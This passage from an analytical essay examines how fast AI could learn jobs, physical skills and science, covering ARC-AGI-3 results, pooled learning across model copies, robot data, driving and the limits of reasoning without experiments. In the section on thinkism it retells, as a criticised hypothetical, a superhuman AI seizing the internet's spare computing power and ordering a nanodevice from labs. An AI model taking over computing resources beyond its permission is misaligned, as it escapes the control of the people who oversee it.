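These models also play the games efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the model with about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. It invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

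The model was more expensive than the human players. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game. This difference will matter less if model prices keep falling.

Some of the gain may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The later models might show the same weakness, but they have mastered dozens of games that their developers had never seen.

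ARC-AGI-3 weakens the argument that because models learn inefficiently in pretraining, they will also learn slowly afterwards. A model that read far more than any person during training can now work out a new game in fewer moves than most people, with no change to its weights. However, the games are short and predictable, and their goals never change. A model can keep a whole game in its context, but keeping a year of work at a law firm there is much harder.

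### Whether job learning is the missing piece

Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. He argued that the most valuable information appears only in deployment, when models learn what an organisation actually does and which mistakes they tend to make there, so developers cannot put it into a training environment beforehand.

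Sutskever similarly pictured a first superintelligence as an able fifteen-year-old, sent out to learn jobs by doing them. It would do most of its learning after it started work. He thought even a company that aimed straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expected that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from how people learn.

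The results of 2026 support Amodei and Lambert on tasks that fit into a model's context. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within six months, with no change to the models' weights during play. Patel still has the better case on learning that has to last. The weight-changing methods in the July comparison had trouble keeping even a few hundred facts up to date. Douglas's prediction has come true only if long contexts and good notes count as a satisfying solution.

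Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument for learning on the job. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. They therefore consider synthetic data a big mistake. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their algorithm, continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to random values. The algorithm's best-known results concern a different problem, in which networks lose the ability to learn anything new after long training.

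Sutton and Javed are surely right that nobody can learn the whole world in advance. A model can't know before it starts a job that the office printer jams on thick paper. But their argument doesn't show that what the model learns on the job must go into its weights, or that there is too much of it for a good set of notes. Their argument is strongest for skills that take a long time to develop and that nobody can write down.

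### Pooling what copies learn

A doctor who has seen a rare disease can describe it to colleagues, but can't give them the experience of having treated it. Copies of an AI start from the same weights, so a developer can collect what each has learned and put it into all of them. This could make up for slow learning. Roughly,

*T* = *E* / (*n* × *s* × *u*)

*T* is the time in hours, and *E* is the experience the system needs, also in hours. Each of the *n* copies gathers experience at *s* times the speed of a person, and *u* is the share of that experience that is both new and useful to the other copies.

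Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to master a job, an AI needs a million, and the developer runs 10,000 copies of the AI day and night at human speed.

| Share of experience that is new and transferable | Time to master the job |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 hours, or about 4 days |
| 10% | 1,000 hours, or about 6 weeks |
| 1% | 10,000 hours, or about 14 months |
| 0.1% | 100,000 hours, or about 11 years |

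A person working 40 hours a week would take about six months. Even with 10,000 copies, the AI is faster only if *u* is above about 2.4%. But once the AI finishes, the developer has as many experts as its computers can run, instead of the one expert that training a person produces.

The AI in this example learns a thousand times less efficiently than a person. If it learned from office work as efficiently as GPT-6 Astra learns games, it would need about 1,000 hours and could finish in ten hours at a *u* of 1%. In practice it would take longer, because some results take a long time to arrive no matter how many copies are running.

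Higher speed adds little in jobs that depend on other people's replies. Most of the gain in those jobs has to come from handling more customers at once, which counts as more copies in the formula.

### How much of the experience is worth sharing

The formula treats *u* as fixed, but it usually falls as the number of copies rises. If a job has 10,000 different situations and one comes up each hour, a million hours of work can include at most 10,000 first encounters, so at least 99% of the hours are repeats. Repeats still help a learner that needs many examples, but eventually it learns nothing from another password reset request.

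Copies help most with learning from rare events. If a type of failure occurs once in 200,000 hours of work, most people will never see it in a 40-year career, but ten thousand copies working around the clock will encounter it about every 20 hours. A system that pools their experience could therefore become very good at handling emergencies, provided that someone identifies them among the millions of hours of work.

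Much of what an employee learns also applies only to one workplace. One shop gives refunds for 30 days and another for 14, and a model that averages the two will be wrong at both. Such details belong in notes that stay with each business. Training on pooled experience should keep only the general lessons, such as checking the refund policy before promising anything. Local details are easy to separate from general lessons here, but much harder to separate in, say, the habits of one hospital department.

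Privacy may rule out a larger share. A law firm can't allow a model to carry what it learned from one client to the opposing side, and a model can memorise passages from the records it trains on. A large company could still pool experience among its own copies. To share it between companies, the developer would need permission or a reliable way to remove confidential details, which are often what makes a case instructive. Some companies already sell their internal records, so the obstacle is partly price.

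Merging the updates is a technical problem. The simplest method is to average the weights of all the copies, which often preserves much of what each one learned if there are only a few. But if one copy among 10,000 learns something that no other copy has, averaging shrinks the resulting weight change to a ten-thousandth of its original size. Averaging therefore loses the rare lessons first, even though they are the best reason for having so many copies. Adding the changes together would keep rare lessons at full strength, but it would apply a common lesson thousands of times and change the model so much that it would probably forget a great deal.

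Developers can avoid this by pooling records of the work and training one model on them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes a small example, in which AI agents attempted chains of linked tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A small Qwen model completed none of the three-step chains. After training on records of a stronger agent's successes, it completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of the ten-step chains. Experience can evidently pass from one model to another through records, at least for short tasks whose results a program can check.

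Pooling lessons also spreads mistakes. If one copy learns a bad habit and the developer merges it into the shared model, every customer gets it. The developer therefore has to test each merged version before release. If the tests take a month, a lesson that one copy learns today won't reach the others for at least a month, even if the training takes only an afternoon.

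## Physical skill, robots and whether a mind needs a body

Ten thousand copies of an AI could learn office work using only computers, but to learn plumbing, each copy would need robot hands, tools and pipes to repair. Few people dispute that physical work takes physical practice. Some researchers go further and think that intelligence itself depends on having a body. If they are right, a system that learns only from text and screens will reach a limit, however much it reads. If only physical work needs a body, a system could become superintelligent without one, because superintelligence concerns cognitive work.

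### Whether thinking needs a body

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and thinks that brains build this model through movement. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gives the example of a new house, which people get to know by walking from room to room, opening doors and looking around. The brain predicts what it will sense after each movement and corrects its model when a prediction fails, such as when a bottle cap turns the wrong way. Hawkins grants that people also learn from books, but considers movement the basic method.

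Hawkins argues in Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles* that language models can't look at the world to check what they have learned. A person who reads that all dogs have purple fur can go and look at some dogs. Hawkins also thinks such models can't discover new knowledge. A model couldn't work out whether there is life on Mars from every scientific paper ever written, because somebody has to go there and look.

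François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and asked whether it would survive more than a few days. Human brains are adapted to a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He added that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and can no longer acquire language when they return. He concluded that intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone.

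Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He agreed that a general learner needs some experience before it can handle a specific problem, but said it did not follow that it needs a lot. His illustration was Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

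(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule is usually within about three percentage points after 200 flips. A fixed guess of 73% does slightly better on this coin but never adapts to another one. Yudkowsky said the part of the human brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed guess, or it might resemble a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner would also start at 73%, but after a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would fall to about 13%.

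Even if the brain's movement system is inflexible, Yudkowsky expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He also didn't see why it would matter if an AI took three days to get used to an octopus body.

He explained the children's difficulties differently. Evolution can let a brain's development rely on anything that is always present. Human ancestors almost always grew up with light, so sight develops badly in a child who grows up in darkness. Those ancestors also grew up among other people. The children's difficulties therefore show what a human brain needs, but a designed mind might not need the same things.

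Today's models have no body and had no childhood, yet they have proved theorems that no mathematician could. Hawkins was therefore wrong that such systems can't discover new knowledge, though his point about Mars still stands. They can also check many of their beliefs without a body, by running a program or looking at a photograph of a dog. When GPT-6 Astra worked out the games in ARC-AGI-3 by pressing keys and observing what changed, it was learning roughly as Hawkins says brains do, in a world of coloured squares.

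Chollet was largely right about the importance of culture. Models became generally capable by training on a vast record of it, and nobody has built the "AGI Zero" that Yudkowsky thought possible, which would teach itself to reason as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. But the models learned this culture from text, without an upbringing.

*Glamour muscles*, a philosophical paper from 2023, defends a different idea of embodiment. It argues that giving a computer arms would add little, because choosing a movement is no different in principle from choosing a word. Living bodies matter, it argues, because they constantly work to keep themselves intact. Whatever that work contributes to a mind, it was not needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

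### Why robot data is scarce

The internet is full of text and photographs, but almost nobody has recorded how hard their fingers press on an egg. A robot learns most directly from records that pair what its cameras saw with how its motors moved. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, compared the supply of such records with the data used to train large vision-language models. He estimated that a person would take about 100,000 years to read and view what one of those models trains on. This is about right for text alone, since someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would read 13 trillion words in that time.

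The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of experience, which many robots had collected in just under a year. At that pace, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up with language models. The figure measures the shortage in 2025 but is a poor forecast, because collection can speed up and robots may not need as much data as language models.

Teleoperation gives the most precise data. A person steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, while a computer records the robot's camera footage and joint movements. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of labour and an hour of a robot's time. A cheaper method is to have people do tasks without the robot, using a handheld copy of its gripper with a camera attached. Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of such recordings from more than 1,700 settings, then added over 7,200 hours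 from robots in real homes. The model's errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the data and the model grew.

Ordinary video is more plentiful. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but said computers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Companies have therefore begun to commission better video. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, first tried to buy data, but the sellers couldn't supply enough of the quality and variety it wanted, according to its *Introducing Index*. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the company now pays people to film themselves doing chores and plans to spend a billion dollars on this in a year.

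Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that 86,000 people take part each week and that Figure receives about 35 minutes of new video every second. At that rate, Figure would collect 2,100 years of video per year and reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in under 50 years. An hour of this video is less useful than an hour of robot data because it contains no motor commands and doesn't show how hard people are pressing.

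Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. Its engineers combined learned models with conventional motion planning to make the machines reliable enough to sell from the start. People help when a machine drops something. Ten thousand robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of experience in ten years, and a million would do it in five weeks.

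Five million industrial robots were already operating in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. But most industrial robots repeat a few movements, and a model would learn very little from another million identical welds. Robot training data mainly lacks variety, and a robot has to be fairly capable before anyone will pay to put it in varied places.

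### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested its new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners nearly met, or make a bed. It had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. Partial success earned no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

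Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model that wasn't pretrained on human video. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) adds that Helix 2.5 matched its predecessor's success rate with half as much task data, although the predecessor had trained at the site where Figure tested it. Robots can evidently learn a lot about housework from video of people doing it, even though the video contains no motor commands.

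The robot is still a long way from replacing a cleaner. If it had a 56% chance of completing each of three daily chores, it would finish all three on about 18% of days. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that a household product would also have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

Robots have become much more reliable at simple tasks in familiar conditions. Generalist, another robotics company, trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of physical data. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that in April 2026 GEN-1 raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. After researchers showed it how to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, they replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with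 that instead.

Twelve seconds of demonstration is too little to teach a robot to grasp from scratch, and Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can already almost do. Robots seem to be learning physical skills the way models learn language, by training on a great deal of data first and then adapting quickly.

Most commercial robots still need training for each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers upload their own data and adapt the company's model to their task. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, an earlier Figure robot did one job at one workstation, placing more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour.

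Outsiders find it hard to compare these systems because the leading American companies mostly publish results from their own tests. Physical tests are also slow, since somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that a start-up with six robots took a day and a half to run 160 trials. An AI improving a robot's skills by experiment would face the same delay unless it could practise in simulation.

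### Simulators and learned world models

Simulation already works well for balance and walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes using more than 200,000 simulated environments at once to train the part of its software that keeps the robot upright. If each ran at normal speed, one hour would provide 23 years of practice. Figure randomly varied the simulated physical conditions so that the real world would look like just another variation, and the resulting controller worked on real robots without further training.

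Grasping is much harder to simulate than walking. Goldberg explains that it depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic details of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A simulation can look perfectly realistic and still get these details wrong. Walking can also fail unexpectedly, as when a Fauna Robotics robot that could cross almost any floor tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

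Another approach is to learn the simulator from data. The learned simulator is called a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. Meta's V-JEPA 2 first learned from over a million hours of video by predicting missing parts. It predicts an abstract summary of each scene instead of every pixel. The researchers then trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict how the arm's movements would change the summary.

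To use the model, an operator supplies a picture of the goal. The program considers many possible movements and chooses the one that minimises

distance = | predicted summary after the movement − summary of the goal picture |

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The robot makes the movement, looks again and repeats the calculation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The comparison model, Octo, had learned from over a million robot recordings.

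| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the difference is large. The model seems to have learned how objects behave from video, so it needed robot data only to learn what its own arm does. If this holds for harder tasks, robots may need far less than 100,000 years of their own experience.

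V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while another world model, which generated video, took four minutes. The researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps for pick-and-place tasks, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. A world model also can't learn about kinds of contact that are missing from its training data, such as the feel of a screw about to strip its thread.

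### A general model in a new body

In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran something close to Chollet's octopus experiment. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), they connected GPT-6 Astra to a simulated two-armed robot without any robot-specific training. The model received camera images and the positions of the arms, and chose where each gripper should go next. Simple software worked out the joint movements. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time across 42 tasks, placing above all 40 specialised robot models on the public ranking. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 managed 0.9% with the same controls.

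The average conceals very different results.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange number tiles into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Stack blocks according to spoken or written instructions | 40% | 2.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |

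Astra did well when the hard part was understanding the task, and badly when it had to be precise or react quickly. While building a tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place as it reached for the next one. With a different selection of tasks, a specialised model could easily have ranked first.

Much of the weakness in simulation disappeared when Astra had more time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that its success rate on the same tasks reached 81.9% when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times as many steps, largely because it noticed its mistakes and tried again. In the paper's tests on eight physical robot set-ups, extra attempts helped much less, since a real robot can break things and wear out. Astra handled objects on a table well but had trouble with cloth, precise contact and long tasks. In a simulation where the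 world kept moving while the model thought, its observations were sometimes out of date by the time it acted.

General models have quickly become better at controlling robots. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* reports that in late 2025 the best model completed 40% of a set of office errands with a robot vacuum cleaner, while people completed 95%. In a test described in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Claude Fable 5 got a physical robot to put a block in a bowl 5% of the time, and Astra 95%.

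Speed and cost are the main obstacles to using such models. In a simulated test by Nvidia, Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Each success cost about $36 in computing. A simpler set-up succeeded 66.3% of the time and cost about $2 per success. But it took nearly 19 seconds per decision, whereas specialised models decide in milliseconds. OpenAI has since merged its robotics team into its general research and applied groups.

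Better control software can remove some of the delay without a better model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that new software let Astra send several commands at once, which cut the median time to stand three bottles upright from 16.6 minutes to 4. The same article describes a November 2026 test of nine general models with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 and could play a toy piano. None of the nine got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 trials they put only five dishes in the rack.

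These results favour Yudkowsky on how quickly a general mind can begin to use an unfamiliar body, though Chollet was right that skilled movement doesn't simply follow from intelligence. Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person also learns to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, but that person already has years of practice with hands. An early AGI would probably plan the work itself and leave the fast movements to a small specialised controller, which it could help to train. The team that tested Astra on physical robots also tried this division of labour in simulation, where it worked well, though frequent supervision by the large model was expensive.

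### Learning to drive

Driving is the physical skill with the longest record of large-scale machine learning. Patel notes that a teenager can learn it with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of childhood.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as experience. Waymo had driven about 20 million test miles by early 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public, and 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. It had also simulated about 20 billion miles by 2021. Tesla's customers had driven about 6 billion miles with its supervised system by late 2025. The table converts miles to hours assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, and counts a childhood as 16 waking hours a day for 16 years, or about 93,000 hours.

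| Experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with practice and childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's road tests to early 2020 | 670,000 | 33,000 times | 7 times |
| Waymo's driverless miles to September 2025 | 4.2 million | 210,000 times | 45 times |
| Tesla's supervised miles to late 2025 | 200 million | 10 million times | 2,100 times |
| Waymo's simulated miles to 2021 | 670 million | 33 million times | 7,100 times |

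Patel's estimate fits Tesla's miles and Waymo's simulated miles, but Waymo's real driving before its public launch came to only about seven childhoods. Most of a childhood has nothing to do with cars, but it does teach people things that help them drive, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. The fleet totals also overstate how much driving the systems needed, because most miles are uneventful and the companies drove many of their miles after the software already worked.

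A model that starts with broad knowledge may need less driving practice. In one demonstration after its release, GPT-6 Astra drove a car around a car park, which is much easier than driving on a motorway. Astra took 19 seconds over a decision in Nvidia's test, and a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers nearly 600 metres in that time.

Machines also have to meet a stricter standard. A teenager can get a licence after a short test, although new drivers crash far more often per mile than experienced ones. A company has to show that its system is safe before regulators and passengers will accept it on a large scale. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a system were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, its chance of completing *n* miles without a death would be

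e^(−1.2 × *n* / 100,000,000)

Cars that killed people as often as human drivers do would have a 5% chance of driving about 250 million miles without a death. A company that wanted to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do would therefore have to drive them that far without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need almost a year to do this, even if their software had been perfect from the first day.

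Less severe accidents happen more often, so it takes less driving to measure their rate. Over its 127 million driverless miles, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Simulation can help engineers find dangerous situations, but it can't show how often they occur on real streets. Even if an AGI learned to drive in an afternoon, it might still need months on the road before anyone had good evidence that it was safe.

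## How far reasoning can replace experiments

Biologists, drug developers and materials scientists, like the makers of driverless cars, depend on results that take a long time to arrive. An AGI might plan an experiment in seconds but still have to wait as long as anyone else for the cells to grow. How long it takes to master such a field depends on how many of these waits it can avoid by reasoning well.

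### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, criticises a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how proteins fold. It then emails orders to protein laboratories and has a working nanodevice two days later. Kelly expected that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

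Kelly argued that no amount of reading would reveal how cells age, because the existing papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell very fast, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their usual pace. Kelly still expected AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would.

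The Higgs boson is an example of the problem. Theorists predicted this particle in 1964, but they could not be sure they were right until 2012, when physicists detected it after building a collider 27 kilometres around.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often have all the facts they need but fail to put them together. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials to make hot-air balloons, but the first well-documented flight with passengers was in 1783. *Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all advanced within about six years. Cells and metals behaved no differently during the war, so peacetime research must have been moving much more slowly than nature allows.

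Another of its examples is weaker. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a greyscale portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, which carries about 168 bits of information. But they had seen better portraits of him before, so they only needed enough information to pick him out from the faces they already knew. Someone who had never heard of Napoleon would have learned very little from the image.

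Part of the scenario that Kelly dismissed has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins well enough to spare biologists a lot of laboratory work. But it depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined in the laboratory over half a century.

### How much an observation can reveal

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines what very good reasoners could learn without experiments. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and each change carries one bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits. The bits form a grid, which scientists study for ten years before a second one arrives. By then they have two leading theories, and the second grid supports the theory that the grids are pictures of objects in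 a five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how the objects' motion is changing. The fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

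He accepts that there is a limit. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Identifying one of *N* equally likely possibilities therefore takes at least log₂ *N* bits. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) cites an estimate of 10^33 drug-like molecules. Log₂ of 10^33 is about 110, so in principle only 110 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could single out any one of them. But no laboratory can run a test that divides all those molecules neatly in half, because a test on one molecule mostly provides information about that molecule and its close relatives.

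titotal, the physicist who predicted that the first AGI would be a buggy mess, replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Three frames might reveal that the world has three dimensions and that objects can accelerate. After that each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 shows almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. Two apples falling side by side also give no sign that they attract each other. They do, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls weighing up to 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a case that kept out draughts.

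titotal had also played a trick on the readers. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects whose code contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

One reader objected that general relativity might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind good enough at mathematics. Both theories predict the same motion for a falling object, so a superintelligence would keep both in mind until some observation separated them. Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky claimed no more than this. But physicists needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit, and of starlight bending around the sun during an eclipse, to find out which theory was right.

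An AGI would be in a much better position than the webcam watcher, because it could read about all of these measurements. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story eventually read the aliens' physics papers, and they learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. titotal's objection applies to questions that existing records can't settle, and titotal agrees that an AI could do the necessary experiments much faster than people did.

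### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei looks for a position between instant transformation and Kelly's answer of "not much". Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that more intelligence may gain a laboratory little if it is short of something else it needs, just as more pilots gain an air force little if it is short of planes.

"Machines of Loving Grace" lists five factors that could limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells, materials and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what anyone can do. The laws of physics set further limits. Finally, some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise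 extend the forecast by only about ten days.

Amodei expects these limits to hold an AI back most at first. Later it could get around some of them, for example by inventing a test on cells in a dish to replace an experiment on live animals.

His boldest claim is that a much larger supply of talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times faster. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, frequently with little money, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

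He adds that some discoveries came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cleverer biologist in 1990 would not have had the viral sequences needed to work out what CRISPR does. Biologists recognised it as an immune system only in the 2000s, after they had sequenced enough viruses to see that bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA.

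Even a tenfold rise in discoveries wouldn't make treatments arrive ten times sooner, because new drugs still have to go through trials. Amodei accepts that experiments on people often take years, though he blames part of the delay on unnecessary bureaucracy.

### Four ways to save time

An AI can sometimes avoid an experiment by extracting more from existing data. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology, more than any person could have analysed. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the system found 735 sets of logical rules and combined them with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses about amino acids. The records could help identify promising hypotheses but couldn't show which were true, so the researchers picked hypotheses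 about five of the amino acids and tested them on yeast grown by robots.

Choosing experiments well reduces the number a researcher has to run. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. As with pass-or-fail training, a researcher learns most from a yes-or-no test when its result is hardest to predict, so one who is already 99% sure of the answer should usually test something else.

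Running more experiments at once helps when they don't depend on each other. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds together in about the time one test would take, but the researcher has to plan every test before seeing any results. Neither extra machines nor extra copies of an AI worker can remove the wait for a result that the next experiment depends on.

A laboratory can also shorten each experiment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026) describes PoLARIS, an automated laboratory that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. The reactions took place in small flowing droplets. Instruments measured each product, and the software used the result to adjust the next recipe. Running the experiments in sequence was practical because each took only six minutes. If each had taken a day, the same sequence would have lasted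 four months. Miniaturisation works well for such reactions, but it doesn't speed up slow biological processes such as ageing in mice.

### A model of choosing experiments

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation to measure how much better choices speed up discovery. An agent looks for productive hypotheses among many useless ones and tests them one at a time. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Intelligence is a number *b* between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent picks the best productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and it then finds a productive hypothesis with probability *r*, the productive share of the pool. Each choice therefore succeeds with probability

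*b* + (1 − *b*) × *r*

A test takes the same time whoever chooses it. The speedup of a smart agent over a weak one is therefore the ratio of their chances:

speedup = [*b*(smart) + (1 − *b*(smart)) × *r*] / [*b*(weak) + (1 − *b*(weak)) × *r*]

If one hypothesis in 20 is productive (*r* = 0.05), an agent with *b* = 0.9 succeeds 90.5% of the time and one with *b* = 0.1 succeeds 14.5% of the time, so the smarter agent is about 6.2 times faster. If half the hypotheses were productive, it would be only 1.7 times faster, because even random choices would often work. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speedup approaches a ceiling of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

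Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each. In the two "mostly known" scenarios, the agent starts with 70% of the facts. In the others it starts with 10%, and there are nine useless hypotheses for every real one. Some scenarios include ten slow steps, where the agent also has to wait for permission. The table shows the average time the agent took to make all the available discoveries, in arbitrary units.

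| Scenario | Time per test | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1 | Speedup from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly known, no useless hypotheses added | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Mostly known, three useless hypotheses per real one | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
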